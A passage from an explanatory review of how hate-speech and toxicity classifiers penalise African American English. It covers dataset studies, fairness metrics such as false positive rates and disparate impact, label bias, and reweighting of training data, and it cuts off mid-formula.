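These two words can explain at most part of the gap, though. The Davidson classifier flags 22.2 percent of AAE users' tweets as hate or offensive, compared with 8.4 percent of white-aligned users' tweets, a difference of 13.8 points. Tweets with either word make up at most 4 percent of AAE users' tweets and about 0.6 percent of white-aligned users' tweets, so even if the classifier flagged every one of them, they would account for only about a quarter of the difference. Davidson and colleagues suspect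 that harmless features of AAE contribute to the rest, but they did not examine which words the classifiers had learned to penalise. Other swear words could account for much of the remaining difference.

The only gap that clearly grew is in the Founta classifier, which labels tweets containing "b\*tch" as hate 2.7 times as often when they come from AAE users as when they come from white-aligned users. It labels nearly all of these tweets either "hate" or "abusive" for both groups, so the groups differ in how severe a label they get. A second word, "n\*gga", may well be responsible. It is among the strongest predictors of hate in the Founta dataset, and AAE users are probably more likely to use it in the same tweet as "b\*tch". If so, this gap also comes from vocabulary, and holding one keyword fixed was not enough to remove it.

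The Davidson classifier labels tweets containing "n\*gga" as hate speech less often when AAE users write them. Davidson and colleagues see this as a sign that the separate class for offensive language helps somewhat. But the classifier still labels 58 percent of AAE users' tweets with the word as hate speech, although many of the crowdworkers had labeled such tweets as only offensive.

### False positives and self-reported race

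Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on the Davidson dataset and another on the Founta dataset, using a neural network architecture that predates BERT. They first checked each classifier against the human labels on held-out tweets from its own dataset. The Davidson classifier wrongly labeled 46.3 percent of non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of white-aligned ones. The Founta classifier wrongly labeled 26.0 percent of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5 percent of white-aligned tweets.

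The 46.3 percent figure is easy to misread because "non-offensive" covers every tweet not labelled "offensive", including tweets labelled hate speech. By Halevy and colleagues' counts, 4 percent of the Davidson dataset's AAE tweets are labelled hate speech and 2 percent harmless, so about two-thirds of the "non-offensive" AAE tweets would have the hate speech label. When the classifier calls one of those tweets offensive, it gives the tweet a milder label than the dataset does. The Founta figures have the same problem.

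The number of harmless AAE tweets is also very small. Halevy and colleagues had 502 AAE tweets in their own test portion of the Davidson dataset, and only 2.5 percent of them, about 13, were labelled harmless, so a single tweet would move the false positive rate by nearly 8 percentage points. Sap and colleagues used a somewhat larger test set, but it probably held no more than a few dozen non-offensive AAE tweets.

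The opposite error, classifying toxic tweets as harmless, gives firmer evidence because the dataset has thousands of toxic tweets from each group. The Davidson classifier made this error on 7.9 percent of toxic white-aligned tweets, but only 1.1 percent of toxic AAE tweets. Its overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3 percent against 87.5 percent). Nearly every AAE tweet in the test set is labelled toxic, so a classifier that leans towards "toxic" for AAE will usually match the label.

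Sap and colleagues then ran both classifiers on the Blodgett corpus and on a second collection, 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, including 3,184 white and 374 African American participants. The figures below are the average probabilities the classifiers gave each class, which are not quite the same as flag rates.

| Classifier and class | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | African American authors | White authors |
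|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Founta, abusive | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The gap is about twofold by dialect and 1.5-fold by self-reported race. A smaller gap by race makes sense, since many African Americans post in SAE some or all of the time. The 1.5-fold figure is the better estimate of the gap for Black users as a group, but the gap would be larger for those who write mostly in AAE.

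In 100,000 random tweets from each collection, Perspective's toxicity score correlated only weakly with AAE (0.056) and with having an African American author (0.042). The correlation with AAE was far stronger in the labelled datasets (0.31 in Davidson and 0.45 in Founta), whose AAE tweets contain many swear words.

### Swear words and grammar

Harris and colleagues fine-tuned two BERT classifiers, one on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset, which let them compare word choice with grammar directly. They collected 50,000 tweets with an AAE score of at least 0.9. The Davidson classifier labelled 28.5 percent of them offensive and 0.9 percent hate. The Founta classifier labelled 19.9 percent abusive and 5.4 percent hate.

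The table gives the labels for the roughly 6,000 tweets with swear words, before and after the replacement.

| Classifier and class | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson, hate | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, hate | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The biggest relative fall is in the Founta classifier's hate class, as one would expect if that class depends heavily on "n\*gga". Grammar made almost no difference. In the full set, the Davidson classifier labelled as offensive 28.3 percent of tweets with AAE auxiliary verbs, 27.9 percent of those with markers such as habitual *be*, and 28.7 percent of those with markers such as "ain't", compared with 28.5 percent overall. A fourth category, which included double negatives, had only 138 tweets.

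Word choice therefore accounts for far more of the flags than grammar does. However, the grammar test only compares tweets that all look strongly like AAE, so it can't show whether a tweet would score lower in SAE.

The swear-word test has problems too. In a hand check of 50 rewritten tweets, 11 still contained a swear word or had changed in meaning. That may partly explain why the Davidson classifier still called 64 percent of the rewritten tweets offensive, but it also flagged some clean ones. One classifier labelled "Nah you my man bruh" offensive, and the other labelled it abusive. Replacing swear words also moved 108 tweets from offensive to hate, which is hard to explain except as erratic behaviour by the classifier.

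Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swear-word experiment. Harris and colleagues had not published their code, and the replication team could not fully reconstruct the list of replacement words. The replication's classifiers also flagged fewer tweets once the swear words were gone, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the list used. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect well, but not the exact percentages.

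Results from the HateCheck test suite suggest that some words affect classifiers' errors much more than others. In 2021, its creators wrote sentences with a known correct answer and ran them through two fine-tuned models and two commercial services. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, all four classified harmless profanity such as "That's a great f\*cking idea" almost perfectly, but were right on only about 18 to 40 percent of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. General swearing appears in many harmless training examples, whereas friendly uses of a reclaimed slur are rare or carry a toxic label.

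Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tried to separate the effect of swearing on toxicity scores from that of other AAE vocabulary. They counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech with more than 1,800 entries, and estimated how these counts affected scores with swearing, word categories and parts of speech held constant. In 500 tweets, swearing had by far the largest effect on Perspective's scores (a coefficient of 0.86 on a common scale), but AAE expressions still raised them (0.22). Detoxify gave similar results. Determiners such as "the" also raised both tools' scores, while words outside the standard parts of speech lowered them by more than AAE expressions raised them. The findings held when the researchers removed every text with a swear word.

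So AAE vocabulary seems to carry some penalty of its own, but the dictionary is an imprecise measure of it. White-aligned tweets contained 1.04 of its expressions on average and AAE tweets 1.49, so it evidently matches a lot of general slang. In transcripts of spoken interviews, white speakers used slightly more of its expressions than Black speakers did.

In the same study, changing the spelling of a sentence raised its toxicity score even though neither version contained swearing. Detoxify scored "I can't forget you" at 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.76, while Perspective scored them at 0.04 and 0.24. Detoxify's score may have risen so much because "fuhgit" starts like a swear word.

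### An audit of toxic-bert

The Davidson and Founta datasets consist of tweets, but the problem also appears in a classifier trained on other text. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a public BERT model fine-tuned on comments from a Jigsaw competition. He took 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 white-aligned tweets from the Blodgett corpus, using a cut-off of 0.8 for each group. He then removed links and user names and averaged the model's scores.

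| Score | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 | 1.9 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.031 | 0.008 | 3.6 |
| Obscene | 0.186 | 0.077 | 2.4 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 | 1.3 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 | 2.7 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 | 8.7 |

Ghimire reports the first ratio as 1.8 and the last as 8.8. The identity-hate ratio is large, but it compares two averages below 0.05. The n-word may explain the pattern across the scores, since the gap is smallest for threats, which seldom depend on a slur, and largest for identity hate. Ghimire did not break the scores down by word, so this is a guess. His own explanation, also untested, is that the training data contains little AAE and the model learned to treat unusual language as toxic.

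The median toxicity score for AAE tweets was only about 0.05, so most score low and a minority with very high scores pulls up the average. For a platform, the relevant number is the share of tweets above its threshold for removal or review. Ghimire found that this share was higher for AAE at every threshold except the extremes.

He calls that share a false positive rate, which assumes that all 20,000 tweets are harmless, though he acknowledges that some may not be. The audit covers one older model, whose makers now recommend Detoxify instead, and relies on the Blodgett dialect model to sort the tweets.

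### Whether the groups differ in real abuse

The main objection to all these comparisons is that AAE tweets might really contain more offensive language. Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. A second objection is that the Blodgett dialect model might select tweets by the same words that classifiers penalise, which would exaggerate the gap.

Simple arithmetic shows how large a real difference would have to be. Suppose a classifier treats both groups alike, flagging a share *t* of offensive tweets and a smaller share *f* of harmless ones. If *a* and *w* are the true rates of offensive tweets in the two groups, then

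gap in flag rates = (*a* − *w*) × (*t* − *f*)

Since *t* − *f* can't exceed 1, the true rates must differ by at least as much as the flag rates do. For the Davidson classifier's offensive class, the true gap must be at least 10.8 percentage points. This is possible if "offensive" includes any swearing, but the dataset leaves that unclear. For the Founta classifier's hate class, AAE users' rate of hate speech would have to be at least 5 points higher than white-aligned users', so at least 5 percent of AAE users' tweets would have to be hate speech. That is hard to believe, because Founta and colleagues put each type of abuse at no more than about 3 percent of all tweets, and because African Americans are often the targets of hate speech. The objection is therefore fairly strong for offensive language but weak for hate speech.

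The second objection doesn't apply to the 1.5-fold gap by self-reported race, because participants stated their own race and so the dialect model can't have produced the gap. Real differences in how much the two groups swear could still explain part of it. The twofold gaps by dialect are less certain. Both objections apply to Ghimire's ratios, since he picked individual tweets by their words and had no labels for them. The second applies less to Davidson and colleagues' results, because they included all of a user's tweets, whatever words each contained.

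Experiments that change a text's wording but keep its meaning avoid both objections. Harris and colleagues compared each tweet with a reworded version of itself, so differences between groups can't explain the drop in flags. This shows that the classifiers react to particular words, but without SAE tweets for comparison, it doesn't measure the size of a racial gap. Pairs of messages with the same content in each dialect would come closer. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* used 20 such pairs, but to test large language models. Resende and colleagues searched interview transcripts for pairs of similar sentences that received opposite scores from the tools they tested. They found 243 pairs. The sentence with the worse score had more AAE expressions in 77 percent of the pairs and fewer in 12 percent. Their standard of similarity was loose, so some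 pairs probably also differ in meaning.

The remaining approach is to have AAE speakers judge the tweets. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, did this for emotion rather than hate speech. They measured AAE in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, mainly by grammar, spelling and slang instead of with the Blodgett dialect model. Only African American annotators fluent in the dialect decided the labels for tweets with a lot of AAE. Among tweets that annotators did not consider angry, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier based on BERT, detected anger in 60 percent of those with a lot of AAE and 25 percent of the others. A higher rate of real anger therefore can't directly explain the gap. The annotators fluent in AAE were also not reluctant to see anger, since they reported more of it than the outside annotators did.

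The models' labels also followed swear words and the n-word more closely than the AAE speakers' labels did, which fits the evidence from hate-speech classifiers. But only three of the annotators were AAE speakers, and about a quarter of the AAE-heavy tweets had only one annotator.

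## How bias and its cost in accuracy are measured

Flag rates on unlabelled tweets measure how often a classifier flags each group's tweets, but not how often it is wrong. To count mistakes, researchers run the classifier on a test set (labelled tweets kept out of training) and compare its predictions with the labels. The table gives invented results for 1,000 test tweets. The classifier "flags" tweets it predicts are toxic and "passes" tweets it predicts are harmless.

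| Dialect | Labelled toxic, flagged | Labelled toxic, passed | Labelled harmless, flagged | Labelled harmless, passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 95 | 5 | 25 | 75 | 200 |
| SAE | 170 | 30 | 30 | 570 | 800 |

### Error rates and equality of opportunity

Researchers calculate two error rates for each dialect:

FPR = tweets labelled harmless that the classifier flags / all tweets labelled harmless

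FNR = tweets labelled toxic that the classifier passes / all tweets labelled toxic

In the invented table, the FPR is 25 percent (25/100) for AAE and 5 percent (30/600) for SAE. The FNR is 5 percent for AAE and 15 percent for SAE. The classifier flags too much AAE and too little SAE, the same pattern that Sap and colleagues found.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two standards for error rates. Equalized odds requires both error rates to be the same in every group. Equality of opportunity is weaker and covers only the people who deserve the better outcome. In lending, for example, those who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In moderation the better outcome is to be left alone, so the rule covers writers of harmless tweets:

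P(flagged | harmless, AAE) = P(flagged | harmless, SAE)

This is the same as equal FPRs, and *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) treats a gap in FPR as a violation of equality of opportunity. By contrast, *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) calls equal FPRs "predictive equality" and uses "equal opportunity" for equal true positive rates (the share of positive cases that a classifier finds). If "positive" means toxic, equal opportunity in this second sense means catching abuse equally well in both groups, so the meaning of the term depends on which class a paper counts as positive.

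### Ratios and differences of flag rates

The classifier in the table flags 120 of 200 AAE tweets (60 percent) and 200 of 800 SAE tweets (25 percent). The difference is 35 percentage points. Halevy and colleagues use ratios instead, which they call disparate impact, and calculate one for each outcome:

favourable disparate impact = share of AAE tweets passed / share of SAE tweets passed

unfavourable disparate impact = share of AAE tweets flagged / share of SAE tweets flagged

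Here the favourable ratio is 0.40/0.75 = 0.53 and the unfavourable ratio is 0.60/0.25 = 2.4. Halevy and colleagues give 0.8 to 1.2 as the acceptable range, which resembles the "80 percent rule" in US discrimination law. Bias against AAE authors gives a favourable ratio below 1 and an unfavourable ratio above 1, so Halevy and colleagues' statement that a value below 1 means bias against AAE authors is true only of the favourable ratio.

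The two ratios can give very different impressions of the same predictions. When Halevy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the Davidson dataset, its unfavourable ratio was 1.23, barely outside the acceptable range, but its favourable ratio was 0.10. These ratios imply that it flagged about 98 percent of AAE tweets and 80 percent of SAE tweets, almost exactly the shares that the crowdworkers had labelled toxic. When a classifier flags nearly everything, the unfavourable ratio can't get far above 1, so the gap shows up in the favourable ratio instead.

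A ratio can also improve while the difference gets worse. Suppose a classifier flags 6 percent of AAE tweets and 2 percent of SAE tweets, and a retrained version flags 20 and 10 percent. The ratio falls from 3 to 2, which looks fairer. But the difference rises from 4 points to 10, so per 1,000 tweets from each group, AAE writers get 100 more flags than SAE writers, up from 40. The same pattern appears with real tweets in the hate classes of Davidson and colleagues' (2019) comparison. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset has a ratio of 2.6 and a difference of 3 points, while the one trained on the Founta dataset has a lower ratio, 1.8, but a larger difference, 5 points. Reporting both groups' flag rates avoids this problem.

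Results also depend on whether researchers count flags or average the classifier's probabilities. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods for making classifiers fairer, mostly on US census data. One method seemed to reduce performance a great deal when judged by its probabilities, but almost not at all when judged by its yes-or-no decisions, which it was designed to adjust.

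### Accuracy, macro F1 and weighted F1

A classifier that never flags a tweet has the same error rates for both dialects, but it catches no hate speech. Researchers therefore report overall performance alongside measures of bias. The simplest measure of performance is accuracy, the share of predictions that match the labels. In the invented table, accuracy is 91 percent.

When one class is much larger than the others, accuracy mostly reflects performance on that class. F1 scores each class separately:

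F1 of a class = 2 × correct predictions of the class / (predictions of the class + labels of the class)

In the table, the classifier flags 320 tweets, 300 tweets are labeled toxic, and 265 are both flagged and labeled toxic. F1 is therefore 2 × 265 / (320 + 300) = 0.855 for the toxic class, and it is 0.935 for the harmless class. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.895. Weighted F1 weights each score by its class's share of the labels, which gives 0.3 × 0.855 + 0.7 × 0.935 = 0.911.

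The choice between macro and weighted F1 matters more in the Davidson dataset, where under 6 percent of tweets are labelled hate. If a classifier is perfect on the other two classes but has an F1 of 0.40 for hate, its macro F1 is 0.80 and its weighted F1 is about 0.97. Xia and colleagues' baseline classifier had an accuracy of 91.9 percent on this dataset but a macro F1 of 0.752. The names of the measures can also be confusing. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) reports "weighted macro F1", meaning weighted F1.

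These measures show little about how a classifier performs on AAE tweets. By Halevy and colleagues' count, such tweets make up 1.4 percent of the Founta dataset, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose only 1.4 points of accuracy. A method that lowers overall accuracy by less than one point may still have changed most predictions on AAE tweets, for better or worse. Accuracy and F1 for each dialect would be more informative.

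### Why flag rates and error rates can't usually both be equal

A group's flag rate depends on its error rates and on its base rate, the share of its tweets that are toxic:

flag rate = FPR + base rate × (1 − FNR − FPR)

If two groups have the same FPR and FNR, only the base rate in this formula can differ between them. Their flag rates then differ by the difference in base rates times (1 − FNR − FPR). The flag rates are equal only if the base rates are equal or if FNR and FPR add up to 1. In the second case, the classifier flags the same share of harmless tweets as of toxic ones, which is no better than flagging tweets at random.

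Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give the example of an imaginary bank that screens mortgage applicants. Ten percent of younger applicants and a third of older ones would repay on time. In both age groups, the bank selects 30 percent of those who would repay on time and 30 percent of those who would not, so its selection rates and error rates are the same for both groups. This is possible only because its selection is unrelated to who will repay. Bargh and colleagues advise organisations to compare base rates before they adopt equal selection rates as a standard.

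Hardt and colleagues object to equal selection rates for two other reasons. First, a bank could meet the standard by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. A moderation system could likewise meet it by removing abusive tweets by SAE writers and random tweets by AAE writers at the same rate. Second, when base rates differ between groups, even a classifier that is always right fails the standard.

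In the Founta dataset, 84 percent of AAE tweets and 26 percent of SAE tweets are labelled toxic, so a classifier can flag both groups at the same rate only by contradicting many labels. Leaving about 730 of the AAE tweets labelled toxic unflagged would equalize the rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, about 0.8 points. In the Davidson dataset, this would take about 880 tweets and lower accuracy by 3.5 points. These are real errors only if the labels are right.

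### Biased labels in the test set

Researchers usually split one dataset into training and test tweets, so any bias in the labels appears in both sets. Suppose 50 of the 100 AAE tweets labelled toxic in the invented table are harmless, and all the other labels are correct. Suppose also that one classifier reproduces every label, including the mistakes, while another classifies every tweet correctly.

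| Measured against the labels | Copies the labels | Right every time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% |
| FPR, AAE | 0% | 0% |
| FNR, AAE | 0% | 50% |
| Flag rate, AAE | 50% | 25% |
| Flag rate, SAE | 25% | 25% |

Both classifiers have zero error rates on SAE tweets. Measured against the labels, the correct classifier is five percentage points less accurate than the copy. Under equalized odds it also counts as biased in favour of AAE, while the copy counts as perfectly fair. Yet the copy wrongly flags 50 of the 150 harmless AAE tweets. Only the flag rate shows the problem here, because it doesn't use the labels.

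Measured FPRs are also misleading for ordinary classifiers, which neither copy every label nor get everything right. The classifier in the first table has an FPR of 25 percent for AAE. If it also flags 47 of the 50 mislabelled tweets, its true FPR is (25 + 47)/150 = 48 percent. Xia and colleagues call the FPR measured on such test sets a lower bound on the true FPR. This holds if the classifier flags mislabelled tweets at least as often as tweets correctly labelled harmless, which is likely when it learned from the same kind of labels. It may not hold if crowdworkers also labelled many toxic tweets harmless.

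Worse labels can even make a gap between groups look smaller. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows this with software that outlines objects in pictures. The researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels and kept the clean ones for comparison. On one dataset of faces, raising the level of corruption from 50 to 75 percent reduced the gap from 11.4 to 10.0 percent when measured on the corrupted labels, but increased it from 5.5 to 17.0 percent when measured on the clean ones. They call this the "biased ruler effect".

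Because of this problem, Halevy and colleagues treat a higher FNR on AAE tweets as a good sign, reasoning that a classifier that passes more AAE tweets labelled toxic may be correcting the crowdworkers. But it may also be missing real abuse, and the FNR alone doesn't show which. The researchers read all 17 AAE tweets that one of their classifiers got wrong on the merged datasets. Ten were labelled toxic but passed by the classifier. The researchers judged five of these harmless (one was "yall trash but cold"), two unclear and three toxic. They also judged one of the seven flagged tweets toxic despite its harmless label, so by their count 6 of the 17 errors were mistakes in the labels. Seventeen tweets are too few for a reliable percentage, and the researchers were judging their own system. Still, reading the misclassified tweets reveals more about whether lost accuracy matters than a more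 precise accuracy figure would.

### When fairness really costs accuracy

Wick and colleagues tested how much of the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy comes from biased labels. They simulated data with known correct labels, then changed some labels in a way that depended on group membership. They trained several classifiers on the biased labels, some with a rule that pushed the groups' selection rates closer together. The classifiers trained with this rule were sometimes less accurate when scored against the biased labels, but they were more accurate than the ordinary classifier when scored against the correct ones. This advantage grew as the researchers added more label bias.

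This result assumes that the groups have equal base rates. Wick and colleagues dropped the assumption in a test with records of criminal defendants from Florida, whose recorded reoffending rates differ by group. Enforcing equal selection rates then reduced accuracy on the labels they treated as correct, and improved it only once they had added enough label bias. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes a proof by Menon and Williamson that a classifier can be both as accurate as possible and fair only if group membership and the true label are independent.

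In an example from Hardt and colleagues, the loss from fairness rules is probably real, because the data record whether people failed to pay a debt, not a crowdworker's opinion. They used 301,536 US credit scores to calculate how much a lender could earn under different rules. With the same cut-off for every race, the lender would make 99.3 percent of the maximum profit. Equality of opportunity would reduce this to 92.8 percent, equalized odds to 80.2 percent and equal selection rates to 69.8 percent. Hardt and colleagues nonetheless warn that the outcome a classifier predicts can itself be unreliable or biased.

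Defrance and colleagues trained classifiers on the records of 856 students, using people's guesses of the students' school results as labels. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when tested against the guesses but more accurate when tested against the students' actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results. Researchers can't run exactly the same check on hate speech, because no later event shows whether a tweet was hateful. The closest substitute is a second set of labels from people who know the dialect and the context.

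Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, showed when a fairness rule can undo label bias. In their model, two groups have the same base rate, but some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels have been switched at random. For tweets, this would mean that some harmless AAE tweets are labelled toxic. They proved that the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the biased labels while satisfying equality of opportunity is also the best classifier on the correct labels. This holds for any share of switched labels below 100 percent if, for example, the disadvantaged group supplies at most a third of the data and the best possible classifier errs in fewer than a quarter of cases.

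The proof works because labels are switched at random, so the AAE tweets that keep the harmless label are still typical of harmless AAE tweets. The best classifier therefore has the same FPR on them as on SAE tweets. Equalized odds doesn't work because it also compares the two groups on tweets labelled toxic. For AAE, these include harmless tweets that a good classifier should pass, so equalized odds excludes the best classifier, as in the table above. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and classifiers, under certain conditions.

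However, mistakes in hate-speech labels are unlikely to be random. If crowdworkers mainly mislabel tweets that contain reclaimed slurs, few of the AAE tweets still labelled harmless will contain one. A classifier could then have the same FPR for both dialects and still flag every friendly use of these slurs. The proof also assumes unlimited data, but the Davidson dataset has only about 100 AAE tweets labelled harmless.

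*How to be fair?* (2024) shows that biased sampling changes the measured difference in flag rates, while label bias doesn't, since changing a label doesn't change the tweet or its author's group. Wick and colleagues likewise found that two methods that equalised selection rates on a skewed training sample overcorrected on new data and became unfair to the other group. In the Davidson dataset, the keyword search selected AAE tweets that contain certain words. If those tweets really are more offensive than the SAE tweets it selected, forcing equal flag rates will reduce real accuracy on the dataset and could let through too much abuse in AAE elsewhere.

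When a hate-speech classifier is made fairer, its measured accuracy therefore probably falls partly because it contradicts wrong labels and partly because it makes real mistakes on a skewed sample. The studies of these datasets don't separate the two effects.

### How few tweets the false positive rate rests on

In Halevy and colleagues' test portion of the Davidson dataset, the FPR for AAE is calculated from about 13 harmless tweets, so each one misclassified raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Xia and colleagues, who split the dataset differently, had 49 such tweets. Halevy and colleagues' test portion of the Founta dataset has 117 AAE tweets, of which 17 are labelled harmless, so each one of those misclassified raises the rate by about 6 points.

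The fine-tuned BERT classifier had an average false positive rate (FPR) of 30.8 percent on the 13 tweets in African American English (AAE), which is equivalent to 4 tweets. Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 13 to 58 percent. The FPR for Standard American English (SAE) was 10.8 percent, so the gap probably exists, but it could be small or large. Halevy and colleagues' ensemble reduced the FPR for AAE to 26.2 percent, a difference of about half a tweet out of 13.

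They trained each classifier ten times and reported how much the results varied. The variation shows the effect of random choices in training, but they tested all ten versions on the same 13 tweets. If those tweets are unusual, more training runs won't reveal it.

Researchers would need about 290 harmless AAE tweets to measure an FPR near 25 percent to within 5 percentage points. The whole Davidson dataset has about 100 such tweets, and the whole Founta dataset has about 200. Even if researchers rotated the test portion so that every tweet was tested once, neither dataset would be large enough. Disparate impact is more stable because it uses all the AAE tweets in the test set, which is one reason Halevy and colleagues added it. Its drawback is that it counts correct and incorrect flags together.

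### Errors of the dialect model

Comparisons by dialect also depend on how accurately the Blodgett dialect model groups tweets. Its random mistakes make a gap look smaller. If the true FPRs are 30 percent for AAE and 5 percent for SAE, and a fifth of the harmless tweets in the AAE group are really SAE, the measured FPR for AAE is 25 percent.

Such mistakes matter most where AAE is rare. If 1,400 of 100,000 tweets were AAE, a model that recognised all of them but also labelled 1 percent of the other tweets as AAE would add 986 tweets to the AAE group, and 41 percent of that group would not be AAE. Labelling AAE tweets as non-AAE matters less, because a few hundred of them would hardly change the average for the nearly 100,000 other tweets.

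The dialect model's mistakes can also make a gap look larger, because some words raise both a tweet's AAE score and its chance of being flagged. The three tweets labelled AAE that Halevy and colleagues judged toxic in their error check were not AAE, and two were abuse aimed at Black people. A method that makes a classifier more lenient towards tweets the dialect model labels AAE can therefore let through racist abuse.

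All three tweets scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the usual cut-off of 0.8 would have excluded them. But a high cut-off can also miss tweets that are in AAE. Xia and colleagues counted every tweet below 0.8 as non-AAE, although Blodgett and colleagues found the dialect's grammatical markers most often in tweets that scored just under 0.8. Halevy and colleagues repeated their analysis at 0.8 and saw similar patterns, so their main findings don't depend on which cut-off they used.

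### Three ways to test for bias

Researchers test for dialect bias with labelled tweets, with unlabelled tweets sorted by dialect, or with pairs of sentences that have the same meaning in AAE and SAE.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled test set | Error rates and accuracy, as judged by the labels | Errors that the classifier shares with the labellers |
| Unlabelled corpus | How often the classifier flags ordinary tweets from each group | Which flags are wrong |
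| Matched sentences | Whether wording alone changes the result | How common the problem is on a platform |

A labelled test set is the only one of the three that measures accuracy, but it has the label bias and small numbers described above. Its harmless tweets may also differ from harmless tweets in general. For example, all those in the Davidson dataset contain a Hatebase term, so an FPR of 30.8 percent there doesn't mean the classifier flags 30.8 percent of all harmless AAE tweets.

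An unlabelled corpus can supply enough AAE tweets for a precise estimate. Xia and colleagues took 20,000 from the Blodgett corpus, and their baseline classifier, trained on the Founta dataset, flagged 16.4 percent as offensive, with a sampling margin of error of about half a percentage point. They treated all the tweets as harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive and the FPR was also 16.4 percent. As a rough check, they searched for 20 random Hatebase terms and found them in about 2 percent of the tweets, compared with about 20 percent in the hate-speech datasets. If 3 percent of the tweets were offensive and the classifier caught them all, the FPR would be 13.9 percent. The assumption that the tweets are harmless is therefore reasonable if only abuse counts as offensive, but much weaker if swearing does too.

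Neither kind of test can show why a classifier flags one group more. Hardt and colleagues proved this more generally by constructing two situations with the same statistics for group, true outcome and score. In one, the best score used group membership, and in the other it used something directly relevant to the outcome, such as income when predicting whether someone will repay a loan. No measure based only on those statistics can distinguish them. Similarly, a classifier that penalises "finna" and one that penalises only slurs could produce identical tables of counts if AAE tweets in the test set contain more of both.

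Researchers can use matched sentences to tell these two classifiers apart. For example, they can replace "finna" with "about to", leave everything else alone and see whether the prediction changes. This test needs neither a dialect model nor toxicity labels, but someone who knows both varieties has to confirm that the meaning and tone are the same, which can be hard for phrases such as "his ass". The result also depends on which features the pairs include. Pairs built around habitual *be* could show almost no gap for a classifier that flags every reclaimed slur.

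## Reweighting training examples

Researchers can weaken the link between AAE and the label "offensive" by changing how much each tweet counts in training, without editing the tweets or their labels. If harmless tweets containing "finna" count for more, the word predicts the label less well, and the fine-tuned classifier is less likely to penalise it. Reweighting also takes little computation, since researchers can calculate the weights once, before training, and use them with almost any kind of classifier.

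Mozafari and colleagues believed they were the first to try this on hate-speech data. They took their method from research on checking claims against written evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had found, in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, that BERT could correctly label 61.7 percent of the claims in FEVER, a popular dataset, without reading the evidence. Always guessing the same label would have scored 33.3 percent. FEVER's writers had often created false claims by negating true ones, so phrases such as "did not" signaled that a claim was false.

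### Finding the giveaway phrases

Both teams looked for giveaway phrases with local mutual information (LMI), which measures how strongly a phrase *w* is tied to a class *c*:

LMI(w, c) = p(w, c) × log( p(c | w) / p(c) )

Here p(w, c) is the number of times the phrase appears in tweets of that class, divided by the number of occurrences of all phrases in the dataset. p(c | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that fall in the class, and p(c) is the same share for all phrases together. If a phrase is distributed across the classes in the same proportions as all phrases together, the logarithm is zero and so is the LMI.

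The first factor keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. Suppose a dataset contains 200,000 phrase occurrences, 77 percent of them in offensive tweets. A phrase that appears once, in an offensive tweet, has a p(c | w) of 1, but its LMI is only 0.0000013. A phrase that appears 1,000 times, 900 of them in offensive tweets, has an LMI of 0.0007, more than 500 times as high.

Mozafari and colleagues ranked two-word phrases for each class in the Davidson dataset and in a merged Waseem dataset of 19,697 tweets. In the Davidson dataset, phrases with "n\*gga" and several anti-gay slurs ranked highest for hate, and phrases with "b\*tch" and "h\*es" ranked highest for offensive. In the Waseem dataset, the top phrases for racism mentioned Islam and Muslims, and those for sexism contained words such as "women" and "feminism". Most of these phrases were tied to the same classes in the test tweets,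 so a classifier that relies on them will score well.

### One weight per tweet

LMI only diagnoses the problem. To correct it, Schuster and colleagues' method gives each training example *i* an extra weight α<sub>i</sub> of zero or more, so that the example counts 1 + α<sub>i</sub> times. For tweets, the bias of phrase *j* towards class *c* is the weighted share of the tweets containing the phrase that have that label:

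b<sub>j</sub><sup>c</sup> = Σ<sub>i</sub> I(phrase j is in tweet i) (1 + α<sub>i</sub>) I(tweet i has label c) / Σ<sub>i</sub> I(phrase j is in tweet i) (1 + α<sub>i</sub>)

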